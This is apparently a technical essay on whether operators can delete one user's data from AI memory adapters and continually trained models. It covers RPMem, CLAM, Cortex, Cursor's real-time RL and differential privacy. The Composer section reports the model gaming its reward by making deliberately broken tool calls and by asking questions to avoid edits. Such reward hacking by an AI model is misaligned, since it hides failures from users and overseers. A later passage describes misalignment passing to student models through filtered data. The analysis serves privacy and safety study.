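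The operator has to clean the list carefully, because each run used about 920 facts and the system removed duplicates only when they had the same name. Ruth's illness might appear once as "Ruth's medical condition" and again as "Tuesday scheduling constraint", each with its own 20 exchanges. If either entry remains, it will teach the new adapter about her illness. The operator also has to delete the old adapter and the checkpoints (saved copies) from each training pass. Copies may also exist outside the firm, because the version Dennis and colleagues tested sends the conversations to an outside model for the first two stages, although they argue that consolidation protects privacy because it can run on the user's own hardware.

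Long training times may push operators toward a method that makes memories harder to remove. Training on facts from four long conversations took 1.5 hours on a data-center GPU and 8.2 hours on a consumer one. If training time grows in proportion to the number of facts, a consumer GPU could handle little more than that overnight. Operators could save time by continuing to train yesterday's adapter on today's facts alone, but then every later adapter would build on the one from March.

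### Folding sessions into a running state

Two systems from 2026 avoid the nightly training run by using a hypernetwork, a neural network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork compresses each session into a fixed-size block of numbers called an encoding. A gate mixes the encoding into a running state that represents all the sessions so far, and a decoder turns that state into a LoRA adapter for the frozen base model.

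Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested their version, *RPMem*, on PERMA, a multiple-choice benchmark about preferences that users reveal over many sessions. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, RPMem answered 85.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 72.5 percent when the model had the full history in its context window. Adding a session took 0.043 seconds, and the memory stayed the same size as sessions accumulated. RPMem can also carry its state over to a different base model by using a decoder trained for that model, so replacing the base model doesn't clear what the assistant remembers about its users.

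The other system, CLAM, combines an adapter with a store of the original text, from which it retrieves up to five passages per question. In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, Suri and Manocha (2026) tested it on LoCoMo, the same benchmark Ameur and colleagues used for LinEra. With Mistral-7B, CLAM answered 55.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 47.7 percent using the text alone and 23.8 percent using the adapter alone.

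CLAM's adapter helped most when the search missed the relevant passage, adding 12 to 15 points depending on the base model. This is useful when a search fails by accident, but it also means the assistant may still be able to answer from the adapter after an operator deletes a passage. On a smaller set of 180 questions, models with no memory answered 1 to 4 percent correctly, while models with only the adapter answered about 20 percent correctly. The adapter clearly contains information from the conversations, but it is too unreliable to replace the text.

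### Taking one session out of the mixture

A small example shows what deletion from such a state involves. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the encodings of three sessions, and suppose the gate always keeps 0.8 of the old state and takes 0.2 of the new encoding. The first session sets the state directly, so

h₁ = q₁

h₂ = 0.8q₁ + 0.2q₂

h₃ = 0.8h₂ + 0.2q₃ = 0.64q₁ + 0.16q₂ + 0.20q₃.

If the manager mentioned Ruth's diagnosis in session 2, the operator can subtract 0.16q₂ from h₃. The operator must have kept the encoding q₂ or the text needed to recompute it. q₂ can't be recovered from h₃ alone, because countless combinations of sessions add up to the same h₃.

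If we take one number from each encoding, say 10, 50 and 20, the state then holds 6.4 + 8 + 4 = 18.4. Subtracting session 2's share of 8 leaves 10.4, which retains nothing from session 2 except a hint that a session took place. This is not exact deletion, because an assistant that had never had session 2 would hold 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. To get 12, the operator has to go back to h₁ and add session 3 again.

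Waiting for the session to fade doesn't fully remove it either. After 20 more sessions, its share would fall to about 0.2 percent (0.16 × 0.8²⁰) but would never reach zero. A learned gate can also preserve information it has been trained to keep. RPMem's accuracy was 86.7 percent immediately after the relevant event and 86.5 percent after further sessions.

RPMem's gate is more complicated than the one in the example because it depends on the content. For every number in the state, it computes the share of the old value to keep:

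zₜ = σ(W[hₜ₋₁; qₜ] + b),

where W and b are learned and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. At session 3, the gate depends on h₂, which already contains session 2. Suppose it kept 0.8 of the old state but would have kept only 0.6 if Ruth's diagnosis had never come up. Subtracting q₂ would leave 0.64q₁ + 0.20q₃, when the state without session 2 would be 0.6q₁ + 0.4q₃. The diagnosis has affected how the other two sessions were weighted, and subtraction can't correct that.

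The operator instead has to restore h₁ and run the gate again over every later session. In RPMem, each encoding depends only on its own piece of the history, so the operator can do this from saved encodings. However, RPMem cuts long histories into segments that overlap by one message, so the message about Ruth could be in two encodings. To delete that message but keep the rest of its session, the operator needs the session's text to encode it again without the message.

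CLAM needs the later text as well, because it uses its existing state to select what to extract from each new session. The diagnosis could therefore have affected how it processed every later session. CLAM also rescales the whole state after each update. Since it already keeps the text, the simplest way to delete a fact is to remove it from the text and rebuild the adapter from what remains. Building the memory for an entire LoCoMo conversation took only about ten seconds with Qwen3-4B.

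A fixed gate would make deletion easier, but Zhao and colleagues found that the learned gate was more accurate than fixed gates tuned for the task. Keeping a separate adapter for each session would make deletion easier still, since the operator could drop a single adapter. But when the team added all the session adapters together, accuracy on PERMA was 13.8 percent, close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among the eight options. They added the adapters at full strength without scaling down the total, so the poor result may come more from overloading the model than from a basic problem with separate adapters.

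RPMem's gate is also shared between users. It has about half a million parameters, and the operator trains it on example histories from the intended application. If those histories come from the operator's own users, deleting the state and adapter of one of those users doesn't remove that user's influence on the gate.

### Cortex: folding new facts into the model

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University and ByteDance, trains new information into layers of the model itself. The model first reads a text, such as an updated fact or the manual for a programming library. It then writes questions that somebody might later ask and answers them with the text in view. Training teaches a copy of the model to give the same answers without the text, and to match the original's internal values at each layer.

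This training changes only newly added parameters. One version of Cortex adds low-rank updates to existing weight matrices, much like LoRA, and the other adds channels beside them. An operator can permanently fold either kind of addition into the model, which then runs like any other.

The team measured success by the share of the text's benefit that survives without it:

(score after training − original score) / (original score with the text − original score),

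where the first two scores are without the text. After learning 50 facts one after another, Qwen2.5-14B with extra channels kept 88.9 percent of the benefit and 99.8 percent of its performance on other tests. The low-rank version kept 80.6 percent of the benefit, and the best existing editing method kept 28.5 percent.

In the extra-channel version, each fact has its own set of about 740,000 added parameters before folding. An operator who deletes the seventh set may not remove the seventh fact, because later sets may have learned it too. Cortex protects old facts by saving the questions about them and having the current model answer them again during every later update. If the seventh fact is Ruth's diagnosis, the model answers questions about it again during training for the eighth fact and every fact after that.

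With this rehearsal, both versions still answered more than 96 percent of questions about a fact correctly after 25 further updates. Without it, accuracy was 40.5 percent with extra channels and 8.0 percent with low-rank updates. Rehearsal might only be teaching the later sets not to disturb the earlier ones, but an operator couldn't assume so.

Clean removal would mean restoring the model as it was before the seventh fact and repeating the 43 updates that followed it. Cortex's procedure for successive updates rules this out because it discards each source text after use. The saved questions can't replace the texts, since the restored model wouldn't know the answers. The questions can also expose private information. A question such as "Should I avoid Tuesdays because of Ruth's MS treatment?" reveals the diagnosis even if the operator has deleted the manager's message.

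Cortex can also train a model to refuse questions about a subject. GPT-OSS-20B learned to refuse almost all such questions, but it kept only 76 to 83 percent of its performance on questions it should still answer. Zhang and colleagues rightly note that fewer correct answers don't prove the knowledge is gone from the weights.

### Sleep: moving content into slower layers

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model made of blocks that learn at different speeds. Fast blocks update often and soon overwrite what they hold, while slow blocks update rarely. The model periodically stops taking new input to consolidate useful content before it is lost.

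The system first calculates the next update to a fast block without applying it. It then adds a low-rank expert, a small module that the model can use when needed, to the next slower block. Training adjusts this expert until the model with the pending update behaves as it did before. The system then applies the update and resets the temporary experts that earlier rounds added to the fast block. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model generates practice text and learns to produce the kind that improves its performance.

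The team tested recall with SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by asking the questions without the passages. The base model answered 31.9 percent correctly. Accuracy rose to 48.9 percent after the model learned one passage and 46.2 percent after it learned 200 together. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on text the model writes for itself, reached 46.7 and 43.2 percent in the same two conditions. Without dreaming, the practice on self-generated text, the new system scored about 36 percent, so dreaming accounted for most of its gain.

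Resetting the temporary experts doesn't delete what they contributed, because the reset happens only after training has passed it on. Removing the new expert from the slower block wouldn't be enough either, because the fast block's ordinary weights have also trained on the conversation, and practice text based on it may have changed the model further. Later rounds can pass the content on to even slower blocks. No record links a fact to particular weights, so an operator who wants to remove a fact has to return to a checkpoint from before the model learned it.

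### What an operator can still delete

In the table, each user has separate adapters or a separate copy of the model. If an operator used Cortex or the sleep method on weights shared by many people, even deleting everything learned from one user would require a rollback.

| System | Whole user | One session | One fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight adapter | Delete the adapter and the fact list | Remove the session's facts and retrain from scratch | Remove every version of the fact and retrain from scratch |
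| RPMem | Delete the state, adapter and encodings | Restore the previous state and rerun the gate over later encodings | Encode the session again without the fact, then rerun the gate |
| CLAM | Delete the state, adapter and text | Rebuild from the text of the other sessions | Remove the fact from the text and rebuild |
| Cortex | Delete the user's copy of the model | Restore a checkpoint and repeat later updates, if the texts still exist | The same |
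| Sleep | Delete the user's copy of the model | Restore a checkpoint and repeat everything since | The same |

The overnight adapter and CLAM are the easiest to remove memories from, because it is practical for an operator to rebuild their weights from readable records. Precise deletion from either is possible only while those records exist.

### What a rollback needs

To roll back, the operator restores a checkpoint saved before the unwanted message and repeats the later training without that message. This requires the data from every later session, the order in which it was used, and the training settings. If another model wrote the training examples, the operator also needs those examples or the same version of that model. The original checkpoints saved after the message are influenced by it, so the operator has to delete them.

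Adapter checkpoints take little storage. The overnight system's adapter has about 10 million parameters, or 20 megabytes at 16-bit precision, so a year of nightly copies would take up about 7 gigabytes, compared with about 10 terabytes for a 14-billion-parameter model.

*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that keeps a 32-byte record for each small batch of training data and an ordered list of the examples. To delete something, the system removes the text from the stored training data and replays the training from a checkpoint. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched the intended retrained model bit for bit, as long as the software and GPU setup stayed the same. Such a match would let an auditor confirm the result by repeating the process, though exact deletion doesn't require it.

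The cost depends on how early the deleted data entered training. If k deletion requests concern random points in the training history, and a checkpoint exists at every point, the average share of training to repeat is

k / (k + 1).

One deletion request means repeating half of the training on average, and nine mean repeating 90 percent. *Unlearning at Scale* likewise finds that replay avoids much of the retraining when requests concern recent data, but that many scattered requests force the operator to repeat nearly all of it. *FIT to Forget* (2026) dismisses exact methods because they take too much computation for modern language models. That is reasonable for a large model's entire training data, but less so for one user's adapter, which may take an hour or two to train.

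To remove Ruth's diagnosis by replay, the firm must also have kept everyone else's conversations since March, which is the more awkward requirement. If it deletes transcripts after 30 days to protect privacy, it can't repeat April's training in June. It would have to delete the whole adapter, or return to the March checkpoint and lose three months of learning. Keeping the transcripts makes precise deletion possible, but somebody could steal them, and a court could order the firm to preserve them, as one did with ChatGPT's logs.

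Storing RPMem's encodings instead of the text would not solve the problem, because the decoder can turn a single encoding into an adapter that answers questions about that session. The overnight system is a better compromise because it can retrain from the list of facts after the firm deletes the conversations. The list is much shorter than the conversations, but it still contains the details the assistant selected as worth remembering, which may well include the most sensitive ones.

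A firm can reduce the conflict by keeping sensitive facts out of the adapter, which did best on preferences in the overnight test anyway. The best time to separate out the sensitive facts is after the reflection stage, while all the facts are still in a list that somebody can read and edit.

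## Cursor Composer: training shared weights on users' sessions

An operator that trains a separate adapter or model copy for each user can at least delete that adapter or copy. Cursor, a coding tool, has trained a single model, Composer, on the reactions of many users and served it to all of them, so no separate file holds what the model learned from any one person.

Cursor's Composer writes and edits code and runs commands for programmers. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on November 30. In mid-November the company still offered Composer 2.5 as its fast, cheap option, with SpaceX's Grok 4.7 for harder work, according to Cursor's *Available models*.

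### How real-time RL works

Developers usually train coding models by reinforcement learning (RL) in simulated environments, where a program can run the code and reward what works. The programmer is much harder to simulate, and may reject working code because it is ugly or solves the wrong problem. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor instead trains Composer on its customers' sessions.

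While people work with the current version of Composer, the app records how they respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. It then calculates how to "adjust all the model weights" to make well-received behavior more likely. Cursor tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, and replaces the old one if nothing has become significantly worse. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

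The speed matters because reinforcement learning works best when the model being trained is the one that produced the behavior. If Cursor trained on last month's sessions, it would be correcting the behavior of a model it had already replaced.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the full reward formula, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. When they compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest and reported without sample sizes, but Cursor can repeat the process every five hours, so it doesn't need a large gain from each round.

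Reinforcement learning offers some protection, since it stored none of the secrets that Tan and colleagues' model had to guess. But if a file on the programmer's screen contains the storeroom code 4271, Composer can copy the code into an edit instead of guessing it. If the programmer keeps the edit, training makes that output more likely. Composer may learn only to copy codes from open files, which would be harmless. Jackson and colleagues report no test of whether it also learns the codes themselves.

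Users can stop Cursor from training on their data by turning on Privacy Mode. With it off, the company may train on their code, prompts and editor actions, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

### Tricks that Composer learned from its users

Rewards from real users also taught Composer ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

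In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits would have kept falling if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who complain when the work isn't done. That seems right for these two, which made the product visibly worse. But if a model had learned a customer's password, users would not notice until it repeated the password to someone else. Because these habits came from thousands of sessions, Cursor had no record it could delete to remove them and had to train them away.

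### What the companies promise after a deletion

Cursor acknowledged this problem in an earlier version of its *Security* page. If a user deleted their account, Cursor would remove their data within 30 days, but models already trained on it "will not be immediately retrained." Future models would not train on the deleted data.

By late June 2026, Cursor had replaced this with a shorter page that no longer mentions trained models. In its current *Delete your account* instructions, Cursor promises to remove all data within 30 days, also without mentioning trained models. Nothing suggests that the practice has changed, but a customer reading the new pages could easily think that deletion covers everything.

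Under real-time RL, even the older promise was weaker than it appeared, because each new version of Composer starts from the weights of the last one. A version released the day after a deletion could keep the deleted data out of its training set, as promised, and still inherit that data's influence from the previous version. The Alexa order also didn't cover influence that remained in the weights.

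Starting a new version from a different base model can discard what the previous version learned from users. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reported that Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, they did not inherit what Composer 1.5 had learned from users, though Cursor could have trained them on data from the same sessions.

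Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* tells users of its consumer products that turning off training keeps their chats out of future training runs, but that the data stays in models already trained and in runs already started. This concerns the training setting, but deleting a chat can't remove its influence from a finished model either. For personal data in its other training material, such as public web pages, Anthropic says it has limited ability to find what relates to one person. It invites people to report answers that reveal their data and considers each case.

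OpenAI's *How to delete your account* says the company erases deleted chats within 30 days unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified them and separated them from the user's account. The last exception matters for training because a de-identified copy can remain after the original is erased, and the user has no way to ask for it. The 30-day limit covers only stored chats, so it gives users no assurance about a model already trained on them.

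In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Divija Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, defends this general approach. Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit a record's exclusion from future training, while unlearning is not yet reliable enough. Kota also argues that retraining for one person would add little privacy if the training was lawful and tests show that the model isn't leaking the data. Avoiding retraining is sensible for a model that cost millions of dollars to train, but the argument depends heavily on those tests, which can miss a leak. Kota adds that one person's influence is diluted across billions of parameters. Models can memorize rare strings, though, so this is less reassuring for a password than for a writing style.

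Deleting files after they have leaked has a similar limit. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, then the name of SpaceX's own coding tool, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. The company promised that all of it would be "completely and utterly deleted" (Axios, *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, 2026), but developers whose code contained passwords or keys might still have to replace them. Replacing a key makes every copy of the old one useless, including any in a model's weights.

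### OpenClaw-RL: training one user's agent or several together

The same kind of training can serve a single person. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while its owner uses it. The assistant runs on the owner's computer and sends each exchange to a server that hosts and updates the model.

The server learns from whatever follows each of the assistant's actions, such as a reply from the user or an error message. A second model judges whether this reaction was good, bad or neutral and assigns a reward of +1, −1 or 0. If the reaction contains a correction, the judge also writes it up as a short hint. The server then asks the original model how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had seen the hint, and trains it to give similar probabilities without the hint. The two training signals are simply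 added together:

L = L(reward) + L(hint).

Hints can carry much more information than rewards. If the manager replies, "You should have remembered that Ruth has treatment on Tuesdays," the hint may mention the treatment, and training is meant to make the model behave as if it had read the hint. Composer 2.5 also learned from hints placed at the point where it went wrong, though Cursor's example, a reminder of which tools were available, is much less sensitive.

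OpenClaw-RL updates the model's own weights. If only one person uses the model, the operator can delete the updated copy and return to the original, but this loses everything the model learned. If several people share the model, their contributions are mixed together, as in Composer.

The experiments show roughly how much sharing helps. Three simulated users did schoolwork with the assistant, and each had a preference the assistant had to discover. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows how many sessions passed before the assistant met the preference without prompting in three consecutive sessions. Mem0, the external memory library described earlier, was used here without any training.

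| User | Weights trained on all three users | Weights trained on this user alone | Mem0, this user alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |

Training on one user and giving the assistant a memory both took about 15 sessions on average, while training on all three users together took about 10. For a single user, then, changing the weights gave little or no speed advantage and made deletion harder, although it avoided filling the context window with notes.

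The advantage of sharing may be smaller than it looks. The server updated the model after every 16 examples, so three users working at once probably produced more updates per session than one. The users also worked on the same homework in turn, and there were only three of them. Still, the studies of frozen models lacked this comparison, and it suggests that shared weights can offer a benefit that separate memories don't. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may encode private information and become a target for attacks.

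### Why a merged update can't simply be subtracted

An operator could train an adapter on each user, merge the adapters into the shared weights, and subtract a user's adapter on request, but the subtraction works only until the next training step.

Take a model with a single weight, w = 1, and an adapter that adds 0.5. Merging gives 1.5, and subtracting 0.5 straight away gives back 1, apart from any rounding error. Now suppose the operator first trains the merged model on other people's data, with the loss

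(w − 3)² / 2.

The gradient is w − 3, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes w to w − 0.1(w − 3). Compare the merged model with one that never had the adapter:

merged: 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.65

never merged: 1 + 0.20 = 1.20.

Subtracting the adapter from the merged model leaves a weight of 1.15 instead of the correct 1.20. The adapter had moved the weight closer to 3, so training on the new data changed it less, and subtraction can't restore the missing change.

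The error grows with further training. After t steps, the adapter's remaining effect on the weight is 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ, which is about 0.17 after ten steps. Subtracting the full 0.5 would then overshoot by about 0.33.

The effect also spreads to weights the adapter never changed. With a second weight, v, which starts at 0, the loss becomes (w + v − 3)² / 2. The adapter still changes only w. After one step, v is 0.15 in the merged model but 0.20 in the model that never had the adapter. Removing the adapter from w doesn't correct v.

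In this example, the operator could work out the right correction by hand. In a real model, the correction depends on how each weight's gradient changes when any other weight changes. For 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers at every step, and the resulting correction is still only approximate. Keeping the adapters separate on a frozen base is far easier.

Retraining from an old checkpoint without the deleted data doesn't fully solve the problem for Composer either, because the later sessions came from people reacting to a model that had already learned from that data. A model that hadn't learned from it would have written different code and received different reactions, which Cursor could only collect by having users repeat their sessions.

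### When an agent's outputs train the next model

An agent's outputs can carry information into new weights even if the operator never merges anything. Suppose the office assistant has Ruth's diagnosis in an external memory and writes, "I've kept Tuesday free for Ruth's infusion." If the operator adds this reply to the training data for its next model, that model may learn about her treatment. Deleting the memory afterwards changes neither the training data nor the new model.

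A filter could catch a reply that mentions the infusion, but it is harder to filter something that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers in the right format and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time. Afterward, it did so more than 60 percent of the time.

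The preference came from an instruction in the teacher's context window, which is also where an external memory puts its notes. In other teachers, the trait was stored in weights, as it would be in an adapter. In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists and trained a student on the rest. The student gave harmful or hostile answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

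The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If both start from the same point, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. An operator meets this condition if it uses one frozen base for all its adapters and later fine-tunes that base on the adapters' outputs. Moving to a different base, as Cursor did with Kimi, probably means the condition is no longer met.

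Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced it mainly to a few tokens that teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too.

These experiments show that traits can pass through unrelated data, but not that facts can. Liking owls is a general tendency that slightly affects many of a model's choices, and a tester can detect it from a shift in averages. A door code is one exact string out of 10,000, and nobody in these studies recovered anything like it from a student. In the closest result, a tiny image classifier learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's extra numerical outputs on random noise. But that student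 received precise numbers instead of text, and it learned a skill rather than a single fact about one person.

The office assistant's habit of avoiding Tuesdays may be more likely to pass to a new model this way than the diagnosis is, because the habit is closer to a trait. The operator can avoid the risk by generating training data with no user's memories or adapters attached. If it wants to use real sessions, it should record which memories and adapters were active for each output, so that a deletion request also covers the training set.

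### Differential privacy

The main reply to all this is that shared weights may be acceptable if no single user can affect them much. Differential privacy makes that idea precise. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one user's data, and let M be the training procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

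If ε is small, the trained model would have been almost as likely without that user. The number δ allows for a tiny probability that the bound fails.

To achieve this, the operator limits the size of each user's contribution to an update and adds enough random noise to the total to hide any one user's contribution. The noise in the average is a hundred times smaller with 10,000 users than with 100, so the method suits a service with millions of users far better than an office with 50.

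Google uses differential privacy in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns to predict words from what people type. In February 2024 the company reported that it had launched more than 30 Gboard language models with this protection and would require it for all future ones trained on users' data. The values of ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the door code from a model that never trained on the manager's data. At ε = 0.994, training on that data can raise the chance to at most about 2.7 in 10,000. At ε = 13.69, the bound allows an increase by a factor of about 880,000, which is no guarantee for a four-digit code. Actual leakage is probably much lower than these bounds, since the definition covers the worst case.

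Strong protection makes larger models less useful. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage separately, so someone whose information appears in many passages gets less protection.

Frequent updates make a strict bound harder to keep. If Cursor released a new version of Composer every five hours for a year, with ε = 0.1 each time, a user who contributed to all 1,752 versions would have a total ε of about 175 by simple addition. A standard tighter formula gives about 47, which is still far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Cursor would have to add more noise or limit how often it trains on each person's sessions, as Google does with phones.

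Differential privacy does cover both routes information can spread by. Anything an operator computes from a protected model, without going back to the private data, has the same privacy bound. This includes later training on unrelated data and new models trained on the protected model's outputs. The guarantee doesn't cover outputs the model generates with an unprotected memory or adapter attached.

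But bounding a user's influence does not delete it. Exact deletion would require ε = 0 and δ = 0. If that held for every user, the operator could replace everyone's data, one person at a time, without changing the model, so the model could not have learned anything from any of them. Useful training therefore leaves some influence in the weights. A deletion request does not change the weights, so the bound is the same before and after it.

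The definition protects the person who supplied the data, who may not be the person it describes. If ten colleagues each mention Ruth's illness to the assistant, the bound on their combined influence is ten times ε. At ε = 1, that allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of about 22,000. Ruth could therefore have less protection than anyone else in the office, even if she has never used the assistant.
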